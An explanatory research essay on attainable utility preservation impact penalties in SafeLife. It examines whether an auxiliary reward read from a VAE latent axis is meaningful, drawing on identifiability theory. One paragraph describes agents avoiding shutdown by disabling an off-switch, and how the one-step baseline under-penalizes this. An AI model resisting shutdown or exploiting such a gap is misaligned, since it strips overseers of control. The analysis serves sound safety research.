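# Non-identifiable latent axes and the arbitrariness of auxiliary goals in impact penalties

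## An impact penalty whose auxiliary goal comes from an autoencoder

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to collect as much reward as it can. Designers write a reward function for the task, which assigns numerical rewards to the results of the agent's actions. Few reward functions cover everything their designers care about. For example, an agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break furniture on the way. AI safety researchers call such damage a side effect. An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from the task reward to discourage side effects, ideally without listing in advance everything the agent should leave alone.

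Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is an impact penalty that penalizes an agent when an action changes how well it could pursue an auxiliary goal, meaning a goal other than its task, compared with doing nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) scaled AUP up to a large game and took the auxiliary goal from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each image of the game screen into a short code (here a single number) and to rebuild the image from it. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. Nobody chose what the number stands for, and a second training run from a different random start might yield a number that follows some other feature of the screen, or the same feature with its sign reversed. If the number's meaning is an accident of training, it is unclear what the penalty protects.

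### The AUP reward

The standard model of an agent and its surroundings is a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value. The optimal action value $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and from then on follows the best possible policy (rule for choosing actions) for the reward function $R$. It satisfies

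$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*_R(s',a')\big].$$

The largest $Q^*_R$ available in a state is the optimal value of that state, or its "attainable utility", which gives the method its name. These quantities exist for any reward function, including one that nobody intends the agent to pursue.

AUP uses a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of $n$ such functions, the auxiliary rewards $R_1,\dots,R_n$. The AUP penalty of an action is the average distance between its value and the value of doing nothing:

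$$P(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q^*_i(s,a) - Q^*_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the no-op (the action of doing nothing) and $Q^*_i$ is the optimal action value under $R_i$. The agent then trains on the task reward $R$ less a multiple of this penalty,

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,P(s,a),$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how heavily the penalty weighs.

A small example shows how the formula penalizes lasting changes more than passing ones. Let $\gamma$ be 0.97, and let the only auxiliary reward be 1 for every time step that begins with a certain vase intact. If the agent waits, it can expect a total of $1/(1-0.97)$, about 33.3. If it smashes the vase, it gets 1 for the current step and nothing afterwards, so the penalty is $\lambda$ times 32.3. Now let the auxiliary reward be 1 for every step that begins with the agent on a certain tile, and let the agent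 step off that tile. It can step straight back, so it loses only one step's reward, worth 0.97 after discounting, and the penalty is about 33 times smaller. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states with certainty in one step each way, the optimal values of those states differ by at most 1 for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. The bound is higher when the way back is longer, up to a ceiling of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

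The formula compares each action with a no-op at the current step, rather than with a world in which the agent had never acted. This choice dates from the original version of the method, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tested in tiny grid-shaped worlds in *Conservative Agency*. Suppose an agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt that will destroy it. Under the never-acted baseline, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step, so the agent does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing with a fresh no-op at each step penalizes the rescue only once. However, this baseline can also favor harmful behavior. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of an agent driving a car, where the least disruptive action, compared with doing nothing from then on, may be to take its hands off the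 wheel.

The other feature is the absolute value, which penalizes the agent for getting better at an auxiliary goal as well as for getting worse. Turner and colleagues include increases because of shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can attain almost nothing, so avoiding shutdown raises its attainable value for nearly every goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would miss this. The one-step comparison can still penalize avoiding shutdown too little, because $Q^*_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of pursuing the auxiliary goal optimally right after the no-op. If the agent could still disable the off-switch one step later, the value of disabling it now is close to the value of doing nothing first. In their example the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$.

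AUP does not require the auxiliary set to contain the designers' true objective. The case for it rests on a guess that attainable values under different reward functions rise and fall together. Spilled paint in a factory hinders every objective that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders the production of everything it could have made. The designers' true objective is probably among those hindered, even though nobody has managed to write it down. If the guess is right, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will tend to preserve its ability to pursue the right one, and the designers can correct a bad task reward before the damage is permanent. Turner (2022) still calls this a "hope" in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

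*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives AUP some theoretical support. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli study an agent that learns its true reward function only later. They prove that, until then, the agent does best by trading off expected reward against its ability to pursue the whole range of reward functions it might turn out to have. The resulting objective resembles the AUP reward but is not identical to it. It also averages over a distribution of candidate goals that reflects the designers' uncertainty, which is very different from using one coordinate of an autoencoder.

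In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a web page about the SafeLife work, Turner now warns that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as the trained agent's goal, since reward acts on a network more like a learning rate for each piece of data. This doesn't affect the AUP formula, which requires only the numbers $Q^*_i$. "Auxiliary goal" is shorthand for the reward function that defines them.

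### Why SafeLife needed a learned auxiliary reward

The auxiliary rewards in the 2019 gridworlds were arbitrary. For each one, Turner and colleagues drew a separate random number between 0 and 1 for every state, and by default they used 30 such rewards. They also divided the penalty by a normalizing term, which the SafeLife formula lacks. The agent learned the action values by tabular Q-learning, which keeps one entry for each pair of state and action and moves it towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The gridworlds had only a few dozen states, so the agent could fill in the table in 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each.

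Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other cell stays as it is. SafeLife adds an agent that can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a living cell next to it. Depending on the level, the agent earns reward for building patterns on blue squares or for clearing away red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing but often stand in its way, and many are fragile enough for a careless intrusion to destroy them. The side-effect score measures this damage by comparing the green cells after the agent's episode with what they would have been if the agent had never acted. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least total effort of shifting cells needed to turn one arrangement into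 the other. Because some levels contain cells that spawn new life at random, the score compares averages over 1,000 further time steps rather than single end states. A score of zero is perfect, and Turner and colleagues estimate that disturbing one green pattern adds about 4. The score is used only for testing, because a training penalty that singled out green cells would teach the agent to pass the test, whereas the problem is to avoid side effects that nobody thought to list.

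SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent that trains for five million steps can visit at most 0.5% of them. A neural network, rather than a table, therefore has to estimate action values for states the agent has never visited. It can do this only if similar states have related values. If the reward is drawn independently for every state, the network can't use the reward of one screen to predict the reward of another that differs by a single cell. Turner and colleagues conclude that action values for such a reward would take an extreme amount of experience to learn. They use an autoencoder instead because its output varies with the screen in a structured way that a network can learn.

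That reason concerns learnability and gives no grounds for thinking that the encoder's number captures something worth protecting. The published reviews of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, include a referee's question about why the auxiliary rewards should be the output of such a network.

### What a variational autoencoder learns

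A plain autoencoder has an encoder, which maps an image to a code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to an image. Training makes the decoded image resemble the original. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the codes can form isolated clusters with large gaps between them, and a code from one of the gaps decodes to nonsense. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which addresses this problem by treating the code as a random quantity in a statistical model.

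The model generates an image in two steps. It first draws a hidden vector $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior. By convention the prior is a standard normal distribution, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The model then draws an image $x$ from a distribution $p_\theta(x\mid z)$, which the decoder, a network with weights $\theta$, computes from $z$. The coordinates of $z$ are the latent axes.

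To find the code of a given image $x$, we have to infer which values of $z$ could have produced it. The exact answer is the posterior $p_\theta(z\mid x)$, but computing it requires an integral over all possible codes, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. The encoder therefore provides an approximate posterior $q_\phi(z\mid x)$. For each latent axis $j$, it outputs a mean $m_j(x)$ and a standard deviation $s_j(x)$, and $q_\phi(z\mid x)$ is the normal distribution with those parameters, independent across axes. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the encoder as the "approximate inverse" of the decoder.

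Training adjusts both networks together to make the following quantity large, averaged over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;\le\; \log p_\theta(x).$$

The left-hand side is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the image, so raising it pushes the model towards a better account of the data. Its first part is the reconstruction term: draw a code from the encoder's distribution, decode it, and see how probable the original image is. The second part, the KL term, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a normal prior and a normal approximate posterior it has a simple form, and each latent axis contributes

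$$\tfrac12\big(m_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \ln s_j^2\big).$$

This term is zero only when $m_j = 0$ and $s_j = 1$, that is, when the encoder's output on that axis is the same for every image and carries no information. For an image coded at mean 2 with standard deviation 0.1, it is about 3.8. Since encoding information on an axis increases this term, training favours keeping only information that improves the reconstruction by more than the increase. With a single axis, training pushes the encoder to use it for whatever helps most in redrawing the screen. The objective does not include rewards, actions or consequences.

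The SafeLife pipeline uses a continuous Bernoulli VAE, which changes the decoder's distribution but keeps the usual prior, encoder and KL term. Pixel brightness can take any value between 0 and 1, yet many implementations score it with the Bernoulli distribution, which describes outcomes that are either 0 or 1. Applied to continuous values, the Bernoulli formula is not a proper probability distribution because it does not integrate to 1. *The continuous Bernoulli* (Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham, 2019) includes the missing normalizing constant, which adds a term to the reconstruction part of the objective and pushes the decoder towards sharper images.

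### The SafeLife pipeline

Each agent in the main SafeLife experiments trains on eight randomly generated levels, for five million time steps in the standard case.

For the first 100,000 steps, the agent acts uniformly at random, spending 12,500 steps on each level, and stores its observations as rendered screens of 350 by 350 pixels in three colour channels. The pipeline shrinks these screens by averaging neighbouring pixels and reduces colour to intensity, so the autoencoder works from a coarse grey picture in which green and red differ, if at all, only in brightness. Because the agent acts at random, the autoencoder's training data will seldom include configurations that take skill to reach.

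The next step is to train a continuous Bernoulli VAE on the stored screens. The number of latent axes, $Z$, is one by default. The encoder has six hidden layers, and training takes 100 passes through the data according to the paper's appendix, but 50 according to its table of settings. Randomness comes from the random play that produced the screens, the initial weights, the order of the data, and the codes sampled from the encoder's distribution during training. After training, the decoder is no longer needed, and later steps use only the encoder $E$.

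The encoder now becomes a reward function. With $Z = 1$ the auxiliary reward for a state is simply the encoder's output, $R_1(s) = E(s)$. (A VAE encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the mean is the natural reading.) With more than one axis, Turner and colleagues draw a vector of weights $\phi_i$ uniformly from $(0,1)^Z$, meaning one random number between 0 and 1 for each axis, and reward the weighted sum:

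$$R_i(s) = \phi_i \cdot E(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{Z}\phi_{ij}\,E_j(s).$$

Each such weighted sum is linear in the code, and drawing new weights gives another auxiliary reward from the same encoder. The weights are all positive, so every auxiliary reward increases with the value on each axis, whichever direction happened to become positive in training. The appendix describes a random draw for any $Z$, including $Z = 1$, where the draw would multiply the single coordinate by a positive random factor.

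The goal this reward sets depends entirely on what the axis came to track. Suppose the axis rises with the overall brightness of the screen, and living cells are bright. The auxiliary goal is then to keep the surroundings full of life, and an action that wipes out a long-lived pattern lowers the attainable value and is penalized. If the sign is reversed, the goal is an empty screen, and the same action helps achieve it. The absolute change in attainable value would still produce a penalty, though not necessarily one of the same size, because the best strategy for filling a screen is not the reverse of the best strategy for clearing it. If the axis instead mostly tracks how many walls are in view, the penalty would fall largely on moves that take the agent somewhere it cannot easily come back from, and living cells would matter only so far as they affected its movement.

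For the next million steps, the agent learns to pursue the auxiliary reward without regard to the task. It is trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small, bounded updates. Turner and colleagues modify PPO so that its value network estimates $Q$ for each action, with a discount factor of 0.97. Each auxiliary reward has its own network, trained for a million steps. The learned approximation $Q_E$ replaces the optimal $Q^*$ in the formula, so an auxiliary reward that is hard to learn can distort the penalty even if the reward itself is sensible.

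In the last 3.9 million steps a new PPO agent trains on the actual task with the penalty switched on. For one latent axis and one auxiliary reward, the formula shrinks to

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\big|Q_E(s,a) - Q_E(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises linearly from 0.001 to 0.1, though the description of one set of experiments gives a starting value of 0.01. The gradual rise gives the agent time to learn the task before the penalty becomes heavy. With a heavy penalty from the start, the agent would tend to settle on doing nothing, which by construction incurs no penalty. The schedule varies a little between tasks. One task gets an extra million steps, and on the task with random spawners the agent first practises on easier levels.

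For comparison, Turner and colleagues also run a version without an autoencoder. Its auxiliary reward is a weighted sum of the pixels in the shrunken screen, with a random positive weight for each pixel. This reward is at least as arbitrary as the encoder's output, but it doesn't require learning what tends to vary from screen to screen.

The encoder and $Q_E$ stay frozen while the agent learns the task. What the latent axis came to encode from the first 100,000 random steps therefore determines the auxiliary goal for the remaining 4.9 million, regardless of what the agent later encounters in the game.

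## What it means for a latent axis to be non-identifiable

A quantity in a statistical model is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the model's assumptions, determines it. A latent axis of the SafeLife encoder is non-identifiable if even unlimited screens from the game would not determine what it tracks. In that case, what the axis tracks, and therefore the auxiliary goal, depends on something arbitrary, such as the initial weights or a detail of the training algorithm.

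### Two descriptions of the same screens

Suppose that a game generates its screens from two hidden quantities, $z_1$ for overall brightness and $z_2$ for the number of walls in view. Suppose also that they are independent and that, on a suitable scale, each has a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees to get a new pair of coordinates:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

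Both $u_1$ and $u_2$ are normal with mean 0 and variance $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$. Their covariance is $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[z_2^2-z_1^2]=0$, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence. The pair $(u_1,u_2)$ therefore has the same distribution as $(z_1,z_2)$. The joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation preserves that distance.

However, the new coordinates mean something different. Take a bright screen with many walls, $z=(1,1)$, and an equally bright one with few walls, $z=(1,-1)$. These screens differ on only one of the old axes, but in the new coordinates they sit at $(\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,-\sqrt2)$, so they differ on both. A decoder for the new coordinates can rotate them back by 45 degrees and then draw whatever the old decoder would have drawn. The two models therefore generate every screen with the same probability, and we can't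 tell which is right however many screens we observe. Yet an auxiliary reward equal to $z_1$ depends on brightness alone, while one equal to $u_1$ depends equally on brightness and walls. Any other angle would work just as well, so there are infinitely many such coordinate systems.

### The formal definition

A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a distribution $p_\theta$ to the observations. In the definition given by Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, the model is identifiable if two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution:

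$$p_{\theta_1}(x) = p_{\theta_2}(x)\ \text{ for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_1=\theta_2.$$

They illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, unlimited tosses reveal it, and the model is identifiable. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a normal number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reporting heads if the number is at least 0. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so $\mu=1,\sigma=2$ and $\mu=2,\sigma=4$ give the same probability. Unlimited tosses would reveal the ratio but not the separate values. A better estimation method wouldn't help, because identifiability is a property of the model and not of the method that fits it.

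Parameter settings with the same distribution are equivalent, and in a latent-variable model a change of latent coordinates connects them. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, call this change an indeterminacy transformation. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the decoders of two equivalent models, regarded as functions from codes to images. (Swapping two hidden units inside a decoder changes its weights but not this function, so it makes no difference here.) The indeterminacy is the map $T$ that takes the code of an image in one model to the code of the same image in the other:

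$$g_2\big(T(z)\big) = g_1(z).$$

In the example with brightness and walls, $T$ is the 45-degree rotation. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that $T$ must meet two conditions if every decoder gives different images for different codes and all decoders cover the same set of images. $T$ must turn one latent distribution that the model allows into another, and the model must allow two decoders that differ by $T$. A VAE with a standard normal prior allows only one latent distribution, so $T$ must preserve it. The condition on decoders excludes much less, because a neural network can represent a very wide range of functions.

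Researchers call a model identifiable "up to" a known kind of indeterminacy, such as the order and scale of the axes, when no other kind remains. Whether the remaining indeterminacy is harmful depends on how the code is used. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if its output is the same for all equivalent models. If the only indeterminacies are rotations, measuring the distance between two codes is an identifiable task, but reading off the first coordinate is not. The SafeLife auxiliary reward is a coordinate or a weighted sum of coordinates.

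Much of the research on identifiability aims to recover the "true" factors behind the data. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that this assumes such factors exist and that the model contains the process that generated the data. AUP does not need these assumptions. Its penalty is well defined by the data as long as equivalent models yield the same penalty, even if none of them is true.

### The impossibility theorem

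The rotation works because the joint density of independent standard normals is the same in every direction. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that changing the prior is not enough to identify the axes, even if the new prior changes under rotation, as a uniform distribution over a square does. Their theorem concerns whether a method can use unlabelled data to learn a disentangled representation, in which each latent axis follows one underlying factor of variation.

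Let $z$ have $d>1$ coordinates, and let its density factorize, $p(z)=\prod_i p_i(z_i)$, so that the coordinates are independent. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps $T$ from the latent space to itself such that $T(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and, at almost every point,

$$\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0 \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

The condition on the derivatives means that a small change in any old coordinate changes every new one. Locatello and colleagues call the two sets of coordinates completely entangled with each other.

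The proof, which also appears in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), constructs $T$ by going through the normal distribution and back. First replace each coordinate by its percentile $F_i(z_i)$, where $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution function, the probability that the coordinate is no larger than the given value. The percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Next apply $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the same function for the standard normal, which turns each percentile into a standard normal variable. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix $M$, that is, a rotation or reflection, with no zero entries. This leaves the distribution as it was. Finally undo the two conversions:

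$$T = F^{-1}\circ\Phi\circ M\circ\Phi^{-1}\circ F.$$

The conversions all act on one coordinate at a time, so only $M$ mixes the coordinates. To show that infinitely many matrices are suitable, Locatello and colleagues use reflections of the form $M=I-2vv^{\top}$, where $v$ is a unit vector with no entry equal to 0 or $\sqrt{1/2}$. In two dimensions, setting $v_1^2$ to about 0.146 gives a 45-degree rotation with one axis flipped.

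One example is a uniform distribution over the unit square, with the plain 45-degree rotation as $M$. The point $(0.5,0.5)$ corresponds to $(0,0)$ on the normal scale and does not move. The point $(0.9,0.5)$ becomes about $(1.28,0)$ on the normal scale, then $(0.91,-0.91)$ after the rotation, and finally about $(0.82,0.18)$ back on the square. Moving one old coordinate from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises one new coordinate and lowers the other, but the map as a whole sends the square to itself and leaves the distribution uniform.

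Suppose an unsupervised method has found an encoder that is perfectly disentangled for the factors $z$. A second generative model can draw $\hat z=T(z)$ from the same prior, apply $T^{-1}$ and then use the old decoder. It produces the same images with the same probabilities. The encoder still follows $z$, but a change in one coordinate of $\hat z$ changes every coordinate of $z$, because $T^{-1}$ has the same form as $T$. The change therefore shows up on every axis of the encoder, which is completely entangled for the second model. Since the method receives only images, it cannot adapt its answer to whichever model is correct. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this holds even with infinite data. With unlimited labelled examples, by contrast, even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier converges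 on a good answer.

### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice. Their theorem covers arbitrary generative models, whereas real images come from processes with particular structure. A learning method may also have an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some of the equivalent solutions over others. This bias helps only if it matches the data. A method that tends towards $z$ will make the same error every time if the real factors are $T(z)$.

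One form of bias is to restrict the decoder. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, prove that if the decoder locally preserves angles, the latent space has three or more dimensions, and at most one latent coordinate is normal, then the data determine the latent coordinates up to their order, their signs, a shift and a common scale. Restricting decoders to functions that preserve volume is not enough. A standard VAE with several axes violates the theorem's condition on normal coordinates. A rotation preserves angles, so if an angle-preserving decoder fits the data with a standard normal prior, the same decoder combined with any rotation of the latent space fits equally well. The theorem does not address what biases VAEs have in practice.

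The requirement of a factorized prior matters little. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for other priors. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, note that an older construction by the mathematician Georges Darmois yields independent coordinates even when the original factors were dependent. They conclude that for independent observations no single fixed prior is enough to identify the factors. Identification can become possible when additional information about each data point, such as its time or a class label, is also observed.

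For AUP, the more important condition is $d>1$. The default SafeLife encoder has only one latent axis, so there is no second axis to mix it with. In one dimension, an orthogonal matrix is just $1$ or $-1$, so the construction either changes nothing or reverses the axis. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think a single axis is arbitrary except in its direction. The axis may still be arbitrary for other reasons, because SafeLife screens vary in many more ways than one number can represent, and which of these it represents depends on the training objective and on how training goes.

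### From factor rotation to nonlinear mixing

The rotation problem is much older than neural networks. In factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many measurements by a few hidden factors, the model is $x = As + \text{noise}$, where $s$ holds independent standard normal factors and $A$ is a matrix of weights. If we rotate the factors and apply the opposite rotation to $A$, the distribution of the measurements stays the same. Hyvärinen and colleagues say this has been known since the 1950s "if not earlier". They add that when there are as many factors as measurements, the measurements have too few covariances to determine $A$. A normal distribution is fully described by its means and covariances, and $n$ measurements have only about $n^2/2$ distinct covariances, while $A$ has $n^2$ entries.

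Linear independent component analysis (ICA) avoids the problem by assuming that the hidden factors, which it calls sources, are independent and not normal. A typical use is separating several voices recorded by several microphones. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined the method as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. An example with points spread evenly over a square shows why non-normality helps. The points' original coordinates are independent, but rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, where a point at the far end of one axis must be in the middle of the other. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, and the independence assumption rules them out. If there are at least as many measurements as sources, the model is identifiable exactly when at most one source is normal.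 Wang and Seigal (2024) extend this standard result to cases with more sources than measurements in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*.

Even then, the order, sign and scale of the sources remain undetermined. The scale is undetermined because ICA does not fix the distribution of the sources, so we can double a source if we halve its weights in $A$. Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that factor analysis does not have this freedom, because it assumes that each factor has variance 1. A VAE with a fixed prior is like factor analysis in this respect.

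Non-normality stops helping once the mixing can be an arbitrary nonlinear function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions, and how to construct whole families of them. Their argument builds on Darmois's construction of 1952. For two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

$$y = P(X_2\le x_2 \mid X_1=x_1),$$

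the percentile of $x_2$ among cases with the same $x_1$. Let $x_1$ be a person's height and $x_2$ their weight. Then $y$ is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. It is uniform between 0 and 1 at every height, and therefore independent of height. So height and $y$ form a pair of independent components that together determine both measurements. But we could equally have started from weight and used the height percentile among people of the same weight. Independence gives no grounds for choosing between these pairs. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd: any observed variable at all could count as an independent component. Assumptions about the shape of each component's distribution don't help either, because we can stretch each component separately until it has whatever distribution we like.

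Hyvärinen's annotated list of *Publications* describes the 1999 result as applying to data without temporal structure. SafeLife screens come in a temporal order, but the VAE objective scores each screen separately and doesn't use that order. Hyvärinen and colleagues find it curious that VAEs usually also have a normal prior, which adds the old problem of factor rotation to the nonlinear one.

### Why two training runs can disagree

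Different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, can lead to different latent axes. Non-identifiability is one possible cause. It is the cause in the simulated coin example, where two analysts with unlimited tosses and perfect optimization can report $\mu=1,\sigma=2$ and $\mu=2,\sigma=4$, and no data can show which is right. Three other things are easy to confuse with non-identifiability.

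Entanglement is a mismatch between an axis and the factors we care about, and it can occur even when the data determine the axis completely. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Suppose one sensor records $s_1+s_2$ and another records $s_2$ alone, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent and have variance 1. The first direction gives the component $0.85\,s_1+1.38\,s_2$, a mixture of both factors. With enough data, every run finds this direction, up to its sign. The component is entangled because PCA's directions must be at right angles, while the directions in which $s_1$ and $s_2$ move the measurements are not. Conversely, a run of a non-identifiable model may happen to find a disentangled solution.

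A local optimum of the training loss is a solution that no small adjustment improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Suppose we fit the frequency of a pure tone to a ten-second recording. Different frequencies produce different recordings, so the frequency is identifiable. But the squared error has many dips as the frequency varies, because a wrong frequency can match the recording for part of its length. A search from a random starting point may get stuck in one of these dips and miss the right frequency, even though the error is lower there. Non-identifiability can also give the loss several optima, as Xi and Bloem-Reddy mention in *Multiple Environments Can Reduce Indeterminacy in VAEs*. These optima would be equally good, because their parameters fit the data identically.

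Estimates also vary because data are finite. Two people who each toss the same fair coin 100 times may count 46 and 53 heads and so estimate different probabilities, even though the probability is identifiable and estimating it requires no search. This variation shrinks as the data grow, with the typical error falling from 0.05 at 100 tosses to 0.005 at 10,000.

Two seeds can thus give different axes even in an identifiable model, because training stopped at different optima or because the data differed. The axes can also be more entangled in one run than in another, if some optima mix the factors more than others. Entanglement alone need not make runs disagree, as in the PCA example. In SafeLife, a new seed may change both the initial weights and the random play that supplies the screens, so comparing seeds can't separate these causes. A more informative test would keep the training screens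 fixed, vary only the initial weights and compare the losses on a large set of new screens. Clearly unequal losses would mean that at least one run had stopped short of the best solution. Equal losses with different axes would be expected under non-identifiability, although two unrelated optima can also happen to be almost equally good. Locatello and colleagues trained on fresh samples from a known distribution, which largely rules out finite data as an explanation for differences between their runs.

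Getting the same axis from different random seeds doesn't prove that the axis is identifiable. A factor-analysis program may choose among equally well-fitting rotations by making the first measurement depend only on the first factor. It will then report the same first factor on every run, apart from sampling error. But if a different measurement is listed first, the program will report a different first factor, with exactly the same fit to the data.

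## What training a variational autoencoder fixes and what it leaves open

In a standard VAE, the fixed prior sets a scale for each latent axis, and the usual kind of encoder favours some orientations over others. The common claim that training determines the axes only up to rotation and rescaling is therefore too strong. If it were true, an auxiliary reward read from one coordinate would be arbitrary in both direction and size.

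The table compares six easily confused cases. Probabilistic PCA, the linear relative of the VAE, is factor analysis with the same noise variance for every measurement. Two of the VAE rows differ in how the encoder represents uncertainty about a code. A full posterior covariance can capture correlations between errors on different axes, while the standard diagonal covariance treats those errors as independent.

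| Model | Scale of each axis | What else training leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Free | Any change of code that the decoder can undo (in the linear case, any invertible matrix) |
| Probabilistic PCA | Fixed by the prior | Rotation and reflection |
| VAE, full posterior covariance | Fixed at an ideal optimum, if posterior variance counts | At least rotation and reflection |
| VAE, diagonal posterior covariance | As above | Order and sign of the axes, and rotation among directions of equal strength (exact for a linear decoder, a local tendency for a nonlinear one) |
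| General nonlinear decoder, judged only by fit to the data | Fixed by the prior | Rotation and infinitely many nonlinear mixtures of the axes |
| VAE with a single latent axis | As for the other VAEs | The sign, and which feature of the data the axis follows |

The latent axes of a plain autoencoder are the least constrained because its objective contains only reconstruction error. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) gives the linear case. PCA minimizes the squared error, but so does PCA followed by any invertible matrix, provided the decoder first applies the inverse. An axis can therefore be a thousand times longer in one solution than in another, or at a different angle to the other axes, without changing the reconstructions.

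### Scale

In a VAE, rescaling an axis still leaves every reconstruction unchanged, but it changes the KL term. Suppose we multiply latent axis $j$ by a positive number $c$. The last layer of the encoder can multiply the mean $m_j$ and the standard deviation $s_j$ by $c$, and the first layer of the decoder can divide by it again. Averaged over the data, the axis's contribution to the KL term becomes

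$$\tfrac12\Big(c^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[m_j^2+s_j^2\big]-1-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln s_j^2\big]-2\ln c\Big).$$

This is smallest when $c^2 = 1/\mathbb{E}[m_j^2+s_j^2]$. At an optimum no rescaling can help, so the best $c$ must already be 1, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[m_j^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[s_j^2\big]=1.$$

The same argument, applied to a shift instead of a stretch, shows that $m_j$ averages zero. Doubling the axis's scale from its optimum would add about 0.81 to the loss per image, and halving it would add about 0.32.

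Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*, derives a more general form of the result. It holds for an ideally trained VAE, but training approaches that state slowly, and a network may not have reached it when training stops. It also requires a decoder that can undo the rescaling without penalty. This requirement fails if large decoder weights are penalized or if the decoder can't resolve differences in the code below some fixed size. The result doesn't determine the shape of the distribution, since codes in two tight clusters are as consistent with it as codes that follow a bell curve.

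For the encoder's mean $m_j$, the average of $m_j^2$ plus the average posterior variance equals one. Since $m_j$ averages zero, its variance is one minus the average posterior variance. If the SafeLife reward is the encoder's mean, as seems likely, its scale can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Kalinin solves exactly a small case with two equally common images, whose codes are centred on $m$ and $-m$ with standard deviation $s$. For a given ratio $k=m^2/s^2$, the optimum has $m^2=k/(1+k)$ and $s^2=1/(1+k)$, so $m^2+s^2=1$. The means are about 1.90 apart when $k=9$ but only 1.41 apart when $k=1$, although the axis distinguishes the same two images in both cases. At $k=0$ the encoder gives both images the same code, and a reward equal to the mean would be constant.

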